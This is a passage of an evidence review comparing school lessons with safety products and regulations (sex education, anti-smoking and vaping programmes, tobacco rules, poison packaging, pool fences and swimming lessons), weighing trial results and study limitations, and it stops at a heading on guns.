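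What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Quick Review of the Report “Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention”* (2010) reports that, among pupils who had not had sex before the trial, 34% of the abstinence group and 49% of the control group had sex within 24 months. About one in seven pupils who took the course therefore delayed sex because of it. The clearinghouse, which checks education research for the US government, judged the trial sound.

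The course would not have qualified for the federal money. It encouraged pupils to wait until they were more ready to handle the consequences of sex, and it did not mention marriage as the standard. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Taking the Morality Out of Abstinence Sex-Ed* describes its tone as neither moralistic nor negative about sex. Teachers were told not to disparage condoms and to correct pupils who thought condoms useless. They also worked with groups of six to eight, where a shy 11-year-old is more likely to join in than in a class of 30.

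The goal an abstinence course sets may matter. *Abstinence beliefs in early adolescence and sexual risk behavior two years later* reports that young adolescents who believed in waiting until they were mature took fewer sexual risks over the next two years, while those who believed in waiting until marriage did not. The study was not an experiment, so teenagers who hold the first belief may differ in other ways, but its results are consistent with the difference between Jemmott's course and the federal ones.

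*Mediation and Moderation of an Efficacious Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention* (Zhang, Jemmott and Jemmott, 2015) examines why the course worked. The course strengthened pupils' belief that waiting would benefit them. That belief lowered their intention to have sex in the next three months, and the lower intention predicted starting to have sex later. The effect was not explained by knowledge about HIV and other infections, or by beliefs about the bad consequences of sex, which the federal rules required teachers to dwell on.

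The reliability of the main result is harder to judge. Across the five courses, 509 pupils had not yet had sex, or about 100 per course, so the gap of 15 percentage points amounts to roughly 15 children. The pupils reported their own behaviour after hours of lessons that favoured one answer. The researchers asked them to sign a promise to be truthful. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2012 study in support of that method, but its journal retracted the study in 2021. The Jemmotts also receive royalties from sales of the course.

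A larger trial randomly assigned 1,319 sixth- and seventh-graders in Yonkers, New York, to the same abstinence course or to a general health course. Twelve months after the lessons, the abstinence group was no less likely to have had sex, according to the HHS Office of Population Affairs' *Evaluation Abstract* (2020). Poor teaching is an unlikely explanation, since teachers covered 92% of the material and about 85% of pupils attended both Saturdays.

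The two trials could both be right, because the Yonkers pupils were mostly Hispanic and the follow-up was half as long, which left less time for the groups to diverge. But the Yonkers trial is probably the better guide for a school deciding whether to buy the course. It had about five times as many pupils as the two groups that Jemmott compared, and it tested the course outside the setting its designers wrote it for.

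Even in the successful trial, many pupils had sex. About 23% had already done so when it began, and a third of the rest of the abstinence group started within two years. In *New Abstinence-Only Program Demonstrates Success*, SIECUS, which campaigns for comprehensive sex education, objects mainly that these pupils needed to know how to protect themselves.

### Virginity pledges

Some courses end with a virginity pledge, a spoken or written promise to abstain from sex, usually until marriage. An evangelical Christian organisation introduced the pledge in 1993, and by 1995, 13% of American adolescents said they had taken it.

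Bearman and Brückner (2001), in *Promising the Future*, used a national survey to follow teenagers who had pledged abstinence. They found that pledgers started having sex much later than others, but only in schools where some, but not too many, pupils had pledged. They attributed this to the shared identity that the pledge gave a minority, which was lost once most of the school had pledged. Pledgers who broke the promise were less likely than other teenagers to use contraception the first time they had sex.

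But teenagers who pledge already differ from those who don't. In the same survey, 64% of future pledgers went to church every week, compared with 36% of other teenagers, and they already expected to feel guiltier about sex. Rosenbaum's *Patient Teenagers* therefore compared 289 pledgers with 645 non-pledgers who had resembled them on more than 100 characteristics a year before the pledge. Five years after the pledge, when most were in their early twenties, 73% of the pledgers and 76% of the matched group had had sex, and the two groups had similar rates of sexually transmitted infections. By then, 82% of the pledgers said they had never pledged.

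Contraceptive use was the exception. Rosenbaum found that among unmarried people who had had sex, 24% of pledgers had always used a condom in the past year, compared with 34% of the matched group. Pledgers were also less likely to have used any birth control the last time they had sex (67% compared with 72%).

The intervention itself appears to have caused this harm, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide because matching can only account for characteristics that the survey measured. Most pledgers had forgotten their pledge or no longer admitted to it, so the teaching that surrounded it may be a likelier reason they used condoms less. Trenholm and colleagues, who used random assignment, found no such harm from the federal courses.

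According to Rosenbaum, the government nevertheless judged abstinence programmes partly by how many participants took a pledge, regardless of what they did afterwards.

### Courses that also teach protection

Comprehensive courses, also called "abstinence-plus", present abstinence as the safest choice but teach pupils to use condoms if they have sex. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* (Underhill, Operario and Montgomery, 2007) covers 39 trials with about 37,700 young people, all in North America. In 23 of the trials, the course improved at least one kind of sexual behaviour, such as abstinence or condom use, and no course made any behaviour worse. The same team's review of abstinence-only courses found that those courses neither raised nor lowered the risk of HIV.

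"At least one" is a generous standard, because a trial that measures ten behaviours has a good chance of finding a benefit in one of them by luck. But luck should also have produced some harmful results, and the reviewers found none, so at least some of the benefit is probably real. Its size is unclear because the trials were too different to pool. All of them relied on young people's self-reports. None of the three that asked about sexually transmitted infections found a significant effect, and evidence of fewer pregnancies was limited.

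The review also found that comprehensive courses did not encourage sex in any of the 39 trials, despite a common fear that talking about condoms would do so. Jemmott's trial had a similar result. Its two comprehensive courses did not significantly delay first sex, but about 9% of their pupils reported having several partners, compared with 14% of the control group. None of the trial's courses, including the one devoted to condoms, made pupils use condoms more consistently.

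Comparisons between states are less useful. *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* (Stanger-Hall and Hall, 2011) found 73 pregnancies per 1,000 teenage girls in states whose laws or policies stressed abstinence, and 56 in states that covered it as part of comprehensive sex education. The gap remained after adjusting for income, education and ethnicity. The paper concludes that abstinence policies clearly fail and may raise pregnancy rates. But states with many teenage pregnancies may also be more likely to adopt such policies, and a state's law doesn't reliably show what a particular teacher says in class.

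### What contraception achieved

Between 1991 and 2004 the US birth rate among girls aged 15 to 19 fell by a third, from 62.1 to 41.1 per 1,000. Santelli, Lindberg and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining Recent Declines in Adolescent Pregnancy in the United States*, estimated how much of the fall in pregnancy risk from 1995 to 2002 came from less sex and how much from better contraception. Their method rests on a simple product:

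risk of pregnancy = share of girls having sex × average risk for those who do

The second term depends on which contraceptives girls use, if any. It fell by 34%, while the overall risk fell by 38%, so the share having sex fell by only about 6% (0.66 × 0.94 = 0.62). Santelli and colleagues attributed 86% of the decline to better contraception and 14% to less sex. Among girls aged 15 to 17, they attributed 77% to better contraception and 23% to less sex.

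This supports the use of contraception, but it does not clearly show that products work better than lessons. Much of the improvement came from teenagers choosing to use condoms and pills more often, or to use two methods at once. Sex education may have helped persuade them, but the calculation cannot show why they made those choices.

Long-acting contraceptives, such as implants and intrauterine devices (IUDs), are a better test because they work for years without further effort once a clinician has fitted them. In Haddon's terms, they turn active protection into something close to passive protection. Winner, Peipert and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness of Long-Acting Reversible Contraception*, followed about 7,500 women in the St Louis area who chose a contraceptive and received it free. Each year, about 4.6 in 100 users of the pill, patch or ring became pregnant because the method failed,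 compared with 0.3 in 100 users of long-acting methods. Among users of the pill, patch or ring, those under 21 had almost twice the risk of older women.

The same project enrolled 1,404 teenagers, and 72% of them chose an IUD or implant. *Provision of No-Cost, Long-Acting Contraception and Teenage Pregnancy* (Secura, Madden and colleagues, 2014) reports 34 pregnancies a year per 1,000 participants, compared with 158.5 among sexually experienced American teenagers in general. The gap is large, but the participants had all volunteered for a contraception study, so they were probably keener than most to avoid pregnancy.

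Stricter comparisons show smaller benefits. Harper, Rocca and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 40 clinics to train their staff in long-acting contraception or continue as usual. Among women aged 18 to 25 who came for family planning, training roughly halved the pregnancy rate, from 15.4 to 7.9 per 100 women a year, but it made no significant difference among those who came for an abortion. Lindo and Packham (2017) studied a Colorado programme that paid for IUDs and implants at public clinics. Teenage births fell by 6.4% over five years compared with similar counties elsewhere. That figure covers all teenage girls in the county, including those who never visited a clinic, so of these results it is the best guide to what a government could expect from such a policy.

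Contraception is therefore only partly a product safeguard, because it protects only girls who choose it. A girl has to know that it exists, want it, get to a clinic and be able to pay. The St Louis project removed the cost, but it also began by teaching participants about each method and stressing the advantages of the long-acting ones. A girl who chooses an implant has to act on that teaching only once, while a teenager who relies on condoms has to act on it every time they have sex. A girl with an implant still needs condoms to protect her from sexually transmitted infections.

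## Anti-smoking lessons, media campaigns and tobacco rules

A cigarette tax applies to every 14-year-old who buys cigarettes, whatever she has learned at school, whereas a contraceptive implant protects only girls who choose to have one. Governments have used such rules against youth smoking for decades, alongside lessons and media campaigns, so researchers have evidence on all three.

### The Hutchinson trial

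In 1984, Peterson and colleagues at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle began a trial of a new anti-smoking course, reported in *Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project* (2000). They randomly assigned 40 school districts in Washington State, with 8,388 pupils, to the new course or their usual health lessons. Assigning whole districts kept pupils who took the course separate from those who didn't. The team followed the children from third grade, when they were about 8, until two years after high school.

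The course followed the social-influences approach, which teaches children to recognise and resist pressure to smoke from friends and advertisers. Fred Hutch's *Landmark School-Based 'Social Influences' Smoking-Prevention Program Found Not to Work* (2000) describes third-graders putting on puppet plays about second-hand smoke, seventh- and eighth-graders practising replies to an offer of tobacco, and ninth-graders re-enacting testimony from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Teachers also corrected pupils' mistaken ideas about smoking. Peterson and colleagues say the programme covered grades 3 to 12, but Fred Hutch says it ended in grade 10.

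The course had no detectable effect on daily smoking. In 12th grade, 24.4% of girls in the course districts smoked daily, compared with 24.7% in the other districts. The figures for boys were 26.3% and 26.7%. Two years later, the differences were 1.4 percentage points for girls and 2.6 for boys, in opposite directions, and both could easily be due to chance. The confidence intervals for 12th grade extend about five points either way, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

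Poor teaching and missing pupils are unlikely explanations. More than 99% of the assigned teachers taught the course, and observers judged that 80% of the lessons they watched got the main ideas across. The researchers surveyed 94% of the original third-graders two years after high school.

In *The Long-Term Promise of Effective School-Based Smoking Prevention Programs* (2007), public health researcher Brian Flay called the result impossible to interpret because the team had not reported smoking rates before high school or at the end of the course. Those figures would help anyone trying to improve the lessons, by showing whether they worked for a while and wore off or never worked at all. A government deciding whether to rely on the lessons needs the figures much less, since about a quarter of the pupils in both groups were smoking every day by the end of high school.

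### Courses in broader skills

The Hutchinson result is typical of courses that address only social influences. Cochrane's *Can programmes delivered in school prevent young people from starting to smoke?*, a 2013 review by Thomas, McLellan and Perera, covers 134 trials with more than 428,000 participants. In 25 trials of such courses, the odds ratio for starting to smoke within a year was 1.00, which means no effect.

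Some courses did better by also teaching social competence, meaning general skills such as making decisions and coping with stress. At the longest follow-up, these combined courses had an odds ratio of 0.50 for taking up smoking. If 20% of untaught pupils took up smoking, about 11% of pupils on these courses would do so, with a confidence interval of 7% to 18%. For courses of all kinds, the odds ratio was 0.88, which would mean a fall from 20% to 18%.

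These figures cover only pupils who had never smoked when the course began. Fifteen other trials measured changes in smoking across the whole class. Within the first year, pupils who had not taken a course did better by 0.04 standard deviations, although courses that taught social competence had some positive results in these trials too. The reviewers could not analyse another 49 studies. *Systematic review of school-based interventions to prevent smoking for girls* pooled 16 trials and found that courses lowered girls' risk of smoking by 4%, with an interval that includes no effect.

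Life Skills Training, which also did comparatively well against drug use, has the best-known long-term result. In a trial in 56 schools in New York State, 26.5% of taught pupils and 33% of controls were smoking monthly at the end of 12th grade, according to Flay. But the analysis left out six schools that had taught the course badly. Such schools may also have more pupils who smoke, so removing them from only the taught group could create or exaggerate a benefit. Independent trials have had mixed results. A randomised trial in Iowa found a 22% reduction in the short term, while a small one in Pennsylvania found a benefit only for girls, which disappeared by the end of seventh grade.

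Flay thinks most courses are too short. Flay's later review, *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects*, describes three programmes of 15 or more lessons that initially reduced regular smoking by about 22%. In two of them, the reduction grew to an average of 28% during high school. The 2007 review had considered only long programmes that already showed short- and medium-term benefits. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the best courses can do, but it cannot show that their length made them work. The Michigan Model, a health course with 30 lessons between grades 5 and 8, at first reduced the share of pupils who had ever smoked by 82%. By 12th grade the benefit had gone, and boys who had taken the course were more likely to smoke. Cochrane found no evidence that extra sessions help.

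### Three national campaigns

Anti-smoking advertising reaches children whose schools teach nothing about smoking. The American Legacy Foundation's "truth" campaign, launched nationally in 2000, showed rebellious-looking teenagers presenting facts about how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and hid their dangers. The share of American pupils who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) attributed about 22% of that fall to the campaign, which implies that most of it would have happened anyway.

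*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared the truth campaign with "Think. Don't Smoke", which Philip Morris ran from 1998 to 2002. The Philip Morris advertisements showed well-behaved teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke. The researchers surveyed pupils in 83 schools three times between 2000 and 2002. Pupils who remembered frequently seeing the truth campaign were less likely to start smoking or to intend to. Those who remembered the Philip Morris campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but no more or less likely to start.

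Memory is a poor measure of exposure, because teenagers who already dislike smoking may pay more attention to anti-smoking advertisements. If they did, teenagers who remembered the Philip Morris campaign should also have been less inclined to smoke. They weren't, which partly addresses this problem.

Davis and colleagues describe a stronger test from the same project. It raised truth advertising to the national average or slightly above in two communities that had previously seen little of it. Awareness of the campaign rose only modestly there, and the communities did not differ significantly in smoking or attitudes. Only 47% of the original pupils completed all three surveys, and one of the four researchers worked for the foundation that ran truth. The campaign probably helped, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests.

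The federal government's National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, which used television, radio and other advertising to discourage mainly marijuana use, did worse. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, surveyed young people four times between 1999 and 2004, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. They found no benefit and some signs of harm. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes GAO's review of the evaluation. Young people who had seen more of the campaign were generally as likely as others to start using marijuana. They were more likely to start in one round of the survey and, among girls and 12- to 13-year-olds, over the whole campaign. With so many rounds and subgroups, one or two bad results could be due to chance, but there were no good results.

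One proposed explanation is that constant warnings about marijuana made it seem common. According to a passage in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, the evaluators thought this possible because the advertisements may have changed what teenagers believed about other children's use. That would be the opposite of what helped in some drug lessons, which corrected students' beliefs about how common drug use was among their peers. Another explanation is that Truth gave teenagers a way to rebel by *not* smoking, while the other two campaigns told them what adults wanted to hear. The government later rebranded its campaign as "Above the Influence" and presented avoiding drugs as a matter of autonomy. Slater and colleagues, also quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found no sign of the earlier harm in the new version.

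Choosing between these explanations is hard because the campaigns differed in product, sponsor, audience and message. Campaigns may also work without attacking an industry. The US Food and Drug Administration's campaign "The Real Cost" focused on the harms of smoking, and *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that exposure to it prevented 348,398 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That figure also rests on an association in survey data, and about nine in ten young people had seen the advertisements, which left few unexposed people for comparison.

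Campaigns also last only as long as their funding. Florida launched its truth programme in 1998, before the national one, with a budget of $78 million. By 2003 the state was spending $1 million on it, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*.

### Why tobacco companies paid for prevention

"Think. Don't Smoke" was one of many youth programmes that tobacco companies have funded since the 1980s. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a study of Philip Morris, summarises research on their motives. The research found that the companies wanted to improve their image, gain allies among politicians and regulators, and prevent effective laws or stop officials enforcing existing ones, not to reduce youth smoking. The programmes also gave the companies a defence in court and diverted money from campaigns that attacked the industry.

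*Harmful Marketing* describes a tobacco industry campaign that supposedly helped parents stop their children smoking. The industry ran it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people, and collected endorsements from doctors and legislators. Its real audience was political leaders, and the companies used it to reassure them that tobacco marketing did not need regulation.

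Commercial interests seem to have shaped the lessons too. According to *Distilling the curriculum*, a study of school programmes that the alcohol industry funded, the tobacco industry's programmes blamed smoking on peer pressure and parents' bad example, and presented it as something for adults. The industry's research had found that this "forbidden fruit" appeal was an important reason teenagers tried tobacco. Internal documents show that the companies wanted respectable outside organisations to deliver the programmes because the public no longer trusted the industry.

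Tobacco companies offered education to politicians as an alternative to regulation without intending it to work. Their motives do not prove that the lessons failed, because a company can fund a useful lesson for a selfish reason. AI companies also pay for lessons, but that alone does not show that they have the same motives.

### Taxes, age limits and flavour bans

The rules that tobacco companies resisted reduce youth smoking, though often by less than their supporters hope. The Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US public health advisory panel, estimates that a 20% increase in the price of tobacco leads 8.6% fewer young people to start using it.

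Cigarette taxes may have become less effective at reducing teenage smoking. Carpenter and Cook (2008) found that higher state taxes reduced smoking among American high-school pupils between 1991 and 2005. Benjamin Hansen, Sabia and Rees (2017) found little sign of an effect between 2007 and 2013. Perhaps the teenagers who still smoked by then were those who cared least about the price.

The town of Needham, near Boston, raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2005. Kessel Schneider and colleagues (2015) found that between 2006 and 2010 the share of its high-school pupils who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7%. In 16 nearby communities it fell from 15% to 12%. If Needham would otherwise have followed its neighbours, the higher age limit accounts for about three of the six percentage points. But Needham was one prosperous suburb, and other changes there may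 have contributed to the fall.

An age limit also depends on shopkeepers to enforce it. *E-cigarette sales to school-uniformed adolescents in China* reports an experiment in which adolescents tried to buy e-cigarettes in school uniform or casual clothes. Many sellers did not check their age. Wearing a uniform reduced the odds of a sale by 61%, and the odds were 98% lower when the seller asked for an identity card. The researchers assigned the clothes at random but could not do the same for the card requests, and sellers who ask for a card are probably more careful anyway. Even so, an age limit that sellers do not check does little more to protect children than a chatbot's request for a date of birth.

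Teenagers can get round a flavour ban by switching products. The United States banned flavoured cigarettes, except menthol, in 2009. Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko (2017) estimated that the ban made adolescents 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes. But more of them used menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipes, so overall tobacco use fell by only 6%. San Francisco's later ban covered all flavoured tobacco, including vapes. Friedman (2021) found that teenagers' odds of smoking there more than doubled compared with other school districts, perhaps because some who would have vaped smoked instead. Critics replied that the survey took place before the city began to enforce the ban, so the increase may have had another cause.

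There is still little evidence on how well rules reduce vaping. *A toolkit for implementing youth vaping prevention initiatives* (2026), from the anti-smoking charity ASH, reports that the share of 11- to 17-year-olds in Great Britain who had tried vaping rose from 11% in 2015 to 29% in 2026, even though shops could not legally sell vapes to under-18s for most of that period. ASH argues that national limits on price, appeal, access and marketing would work best, and a law passed in 2026 gives the government new powers over flavours, packaging and promotion. Australia tightened its rules in 2024, and *Exploring the influence of vaping on the pharmacokinetic fate of inhaled therapeutics* reports that vaping then fell by 28% among people aged 15 to 29, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from the law.

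If the New York result for Life Skills Training is right, a good course may prevent more smoking than a 20% price increase. But the price increase reaches every child who buys cigarettes, including those at schools that taught the course badly.

### Lessons about vaping

Research on vaping lessons is recent and inconsistent. Gardner, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of School-Based Preventive Interventions*, found 11 studies with 36,275 pupils. They could pool five of the studies for their main question, whether programmes stopped pupils from starting to vape. The odds ratio was a statistically significant 0.40 straight after the programmes and a non-significant 0.43 at the longest follow-up.

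The two estimates are almost the same, so they don't show that the benefit wore off. The later one is just less precise, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.12. When the researchers dropped studies with less than a year of follow-up, the result was 0.35 and significant again. The larger problem is that the studies' results varied so much that a new programme might plausibly have an odds ratio anywhere from 0.06 (near-total prevention) to 3.31 (a large increase in vaping). The studies also tested very different things, including a ban on smoking in school grounds. In a Canadian study that the researchers could not pool with the others, pupils at a school that held a "theme week" were more likely to start vaping. Gardner and colleagues rated the certainty of their main result as very low.

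Later studies also show a gap between what pupils learn and what they do. In *Vaping Education*, Duke-Marks, Hinnant and colleagues (2025) waited until pupils in a southeastern US state had finished a short course, then asked what they had known before it and what they knew now. Pupils reported learning a good deal, though they may have exaggerated how little they had known before. In the first year, those who reported learning more vaped less often, but this link disappeared in the second year.

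McCauley, Lung and colleagues (2026) studied a free Stanford University course that schools in all 50 states have used, in *Reach and impact of you and me, together vape-free*. Middle- and high-school pupils came to see vaping as slightly more harmful. Their average rating of how hard it would be to refuse a friend's vape, where 1 means very easy, was 1.61 before the lessons and 1.62 after. As in the *All Stars* drug lessons, pupils already thought they could say no. The study had no control group, and only about half as many pupils completed the second survey as the first.

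*A pilot stratified cluster randomized trial* (Dalisay, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned eight middle schools in Guam, with 538 pupils, to four refusal lessons or their usual health classes. Three months later, pupils who had the lessons were less open to vaping in future, but not clearly less likely to have started. The odds ratio for starting was 0.70, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.45, so the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. Pupils were 12 on average and 29% had already vaped, so the lessons also came late for many of them.

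The best evidence for vaping lessons comes from Australia. In *Results from a cluster randomised controlled trial of a school-based eHealth intervention*, Gardner, Newton and colleagues randomly assigned 40 secondary schools, with 5,157 pupils aged about 13, to either the OurFutures Vaping programme or standard health education. Pupils in the programme took four 40-minute lessons, half online cartoon stories and half class activities. The table shows odds ratios from Gardner's *A cluster randomised controlled trial of a school-based eHealth intervention*, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

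| Outcome | Straight after the lessons | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaped in the past 12 months | 0.70 (0.37–1.35) | 0.48 (0.24–0.95) | 0.35 (0.18–0.66) |
| Vaped in the past 30 days | 0.40 (0.14–1.14) | 0.32 (0.11–0.94) | 0.40 (0.15–1.07) |

The researchers had chosen vaping in the past year, measured 12 months after the lessons, as their main outcome. If 10% of untaught pupils vaped that year, an odds ratio of 0.35 means that about 4% of taught pupils did. The benefit appears to grow over time partly because the question asks about the past 12 months. Straight after the lessons, most of that period falls before them, while a year later all of it falls after them. The 30-day results don't have this problem, and they stay roughly level, though the last is not statistically significant.

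This is a large effect for less than three hours of teaching, and the University of Sydney (2025), where the programme was developed, calls it one of the most successful school strategies in the world. But the result relies on pupils' own reports of vaping. Six of the researchers also developed the programme, which the university has commercialised and a non-profit distributes. Every school in the trial was independent or Catholic, because the team ran out of time to get ethical approval for public schools. According to Clinical Trials Finder, a replication is under way in 12 public schools, which should show whether the result holds more widely. The programme has already reached more than 180,000 pupils.

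Pupils in both groups lived under some of the strictest vaping laws in the world, so the laws cannot explain the difference between the groups. Generation Without Tobacco's *Australian school vaping prevention program reduces teen use by 65%* suggests that the laws may have made the lessons more effective, since it is easier to stick to a decision not to vape when vapes are hard to buy. The trial measured the effect of adding four lessons to such laws and did not test whether the lessons could replace them.

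## Childhood injuries: safety lessons compared with safer products and licensing rules

Campaigners in Essex County, Ontario, spent ten years teaching families how to stop young children swallowing medicines and household poisons, with little success. Local paediatricians and pharmacists then began supplying all prescription tablets and capsules in containers that small children could not easily open, and accidental swallowing fell sharply. According to *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, results like this helped persuade Congress to pass a packaging law in 1970.

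People in Essex County tried both lessons and a safer product against the same danger, so the two can be compared fairly directly, unlike in the vaping trials. Injury researchers have several comparisons of this kind, but they have seldom tested both approaches equally well.

| Hazard | Main evidence on lessons | Main evidence on products and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Controlled trial of warning stickers | Before-and-after comparisons, some adjusted for other trends |
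| Drowning | Observational studies of swimming lessons | Case-control studies of pool fences |
| Guns | Small randomised trials | Comparisons between states with different storage laws |
| Driving | Randomised trials, one of them very large | Mostly before-and-after comparisons of licensing rules |

A case-control study looks back at children who were harmed and similar children who were not. Careful families may be more likely to have fences, so some of a fence's apparent benefit may come from those families' other habits. A before-and-after comparison can also make a safety measure look more effective than it is. A product evaluated in either way therefore needs a larger apparent effect than a lesson for the evidence to be equally convincing.

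### Poisoning

A Pittsburgh children's hospital introduced Mr. Yuk, a bright green sticker of a grimacing face, in 1971. Parents put the sticker on dangerous products and teach their children not to touch anything that has it.

In New Zealand, *A controlled field trial of a poisoning prevention method* (1982) compared 583 families who received the stickers with 543 who did not, all with children aged 2 or 3. The two groups did not differ significantly in poisonings or in the level of hazard in the home. Parents had not labelled everything, and many children swallowed things that could not have been labelled. A few swallowed something that did have a sticker. About 40% of the families either never used the stickers or complained about them.

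Most American poison centres have since dropped Mr. Yuk. *Do you remember Mr. Yuk?*, from the Northern New England Poison Center (NNEPC), explains that a well-trained child might assume that a product without a sticker was safe. The face may also have attracted some children. The campaign targeted children of early school age, but those at most risk are between 13 months and 2 years old.

Child-resistant packaging requires much less of the child. The usual design needs two different movements at once, such as pushing and turning, which most small children can't combine. To test a package, researchers give it to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, in pairs. The children have five minutes to try to open it, then watch an adult open it, then have five more minutes to try. The package passes if no more than 40 of the 200 children (20%) open it. The law requires only that opening the package be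 "significantly difficult" for children under 5. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, describes the packaging as mainly a way to delay a child until an adult notices.

Child-resistant packaging also has to be easy enough for adults to use, or it may not protect children. The first version of the test required 90 out of 100 adults to open and close the package within five minutes, but those adults were all between 18 and 45. In 1986 the CPSC found that children were being poisoned by their grandparents' medicines. Many older people could not manage the caps, so they left them loose or off. Since 1998 most packages have had to pass with adults aged 50 to 70.

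In early results, pharmacists around an army and air force base in Washington State recorded 27 accidental swallowings after switching to the new containers, compared with an expected 210. Accidental poisoning deaths among American children under 5 also fell, from 216 in 1972 to 55 in 1981 and 17 in 2018, the lowest number on record (Bragg, 2025, *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*).

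Packaging does not account for all of that decline. Palmisano's 1981 article, *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children*, notes that the death rate had already fallen by about a quarter between the early 1960s and 1967. Manufacturers had also agreed to sell children's aspirin in bottles of no more than 36 tablets, a dose unlikely to kill. That limit is also a passive safeguard, but it makes the effect of the caps harder to isolate.

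Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, tried to separate the effect of the packaging from these other changes. For prescription medicines, he allowed for changes in how much medicine people took and for the long decline in accidental child deaths overall. He estimated that packaging had reduced deaths by up to 45% from the level expected without it, or about 24 deaths a year. For aspirin, he estimated a reduction of 34%, or about 90 deaths between 1973 and 1990. The CPSC combines these results into a total of more than 900 lives saved by 2005, apparently assuming that the benefit continued after the years Rodgers studied.

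These estimates come from the agency that enforces the law, and no statistical adjustment can remove the effect of every other cause. But they are well below the raw fall in deaths, which suggests that the adjustment removed a good deal of it. The New Zealand trial found no comparable benefit from stickers. *Prevention of unintentional injuries in children under five years* reports that in 2008 the World Health Organization classed packaging laws as effective but said there was insufficient evidence for teaching children to avoid poisons.

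Education might help where packaging falls short. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues studied 4,496 calls to five poison centres in 2017. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription drugs, somebody had already taken the medicine out of its original package. Often an adult had moved the pills to a weekly organiser, dropped one on the floor or left one out to take with a meal. Palmisano thought teaching adults to use safety caps properly would do more good than general safety campaigns. Agarwal and colleagues suggest teaching grandparents as well as parents, but also sealing each pill in its own child-resistant pocket, which would protect it until somebody took it.

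Deaths have also risen again, with 97 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. Bragg attributes 66 of the 2023 deaths to a category that covers narcotics, including prescribed opioids and illegal drugs. Rules about medicine bottles cannot prevent deaths from drugs that were never sold in them.

### Drowning

A fence around a swimming pool protects a toddler who has slipped out of the house unnoticed. *Pool fencing for preventing drowning in children*, a Cochrane review, found an odds ratio of 0.27 for drowning or nearly drowning in a fenced pool compared with an unfenced one. Because such accidents are rare, this means the risk was about 73% lower in fenced pools, with a confidence interval of roughly 53% to 84%.

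The fence's design matters a great deal. Many pools have a fence on three sides and the house on the fourth, so a child can still walk out of the back door and into the water. The review found that the risk was 83% lower with a fence on all four sides than with one on three. It recommends self-latching gates, since people may forget to close a gate behind them.

Parents who pay for a four-sided pool fence may also watch their children more closely. Comparing four-sided fences with three-sided ones partly addresses this problem, because both groups of families had fences. The result also fits the obvious explanation that the fourth side blocks the route from the house to the pool.

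Australia has required pool fences for longer than most countries. According to *Improving Pool Fencing Legislation in Queensland, Australia*, about seven children a year drowned in Brisbane alone during the 1970s, when the country's home-pool drownings peaked. In 2015–16, nine drowned in the whole of Australia. Much else changed in those 40 years, so the figures are only a rough guide to the laws' effect.

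*Cost-benefit analysis of universal pool fencing for Texas households with young children* estimates that four-sided fences would prevent 174 drownings a year in Texas and save $1.37 for every dollar spent. But the CPSC counted only 379 fatal pool and spa drownings of children under 15 in the whole United States in 2023, so the Texas drowning estimate either includes many drownings that children survive or is much too high.

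Among these hazards, the case for education is strongest for drowning. Brenner and colleagues (2009) compared children who had drowned with similar children who had not. *Hypothesized mechanisms of death in swimming* summarises their finding that formal swimming lessons were associated with an 88% lower risk of drowning among 1- to 4-year-olds. Brenner's study included only 88 deaths across ages 1 to 19, and the confidence interval for the youngest group ran from a 3% to a 99% reduction. The lessons probably helped, but this study can't show by how much.

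The largest reported benefit comes from Bangladesh, where most child drownings happen in ponds and ditches near home. Rahman and colleagues (2012) found that children who had taken a survival swimming course called SwimSafe were 93% less likely to drown than children who had not. The researchers did not assign children to the course at random, but differences between families are unlikely to explain all of an effect that large.

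In 2021 the WHO strongly recommended teaching children basic swimming and water safety, but the review behind this recommendation had found evidence of very low certainty, as Criel, Severijns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Basic swimming or water safety skills training for drowning prevention in children*. *Effectiveness of interventions to prevent drowning among children under age 20 years*, a 2024 review, rates fencing as effective and swimming lessons from the age of 6 as promising.

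In swimming lessons, unlike most lessons in drug and sex education, a child practises the skill in water until she can do it, and an instructor can see whether she has succeeded. She will also want to use the skill if she falls in, whereas children who are offered a cigarette do not always want to refuse it.

Swimming lessons can work where a fence is impossible, such as on a riverbank, but they may also make parents less careful. Morrongiello and colleagues (2014) followed 387 Canadian parents whose 2- to 5-year-olds were taking lessons. *Using ERIC to Assess Implementation Science in Drowning Prevention Interventions* reports that the parents became more confident that their children could keep themselves from drowning, and that the more confident they were, the less supervision they thought the children needed. The study had no control group, most parents dropped out before the end, and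 the researchers measured beliefs rather than supervision or drownings. Still, a 3-year-old who can swim a few metres is not safe alone by a pool, and if lessons persuaded her parents that she was, this could cancel some of the lessons' benefit.

### Guns

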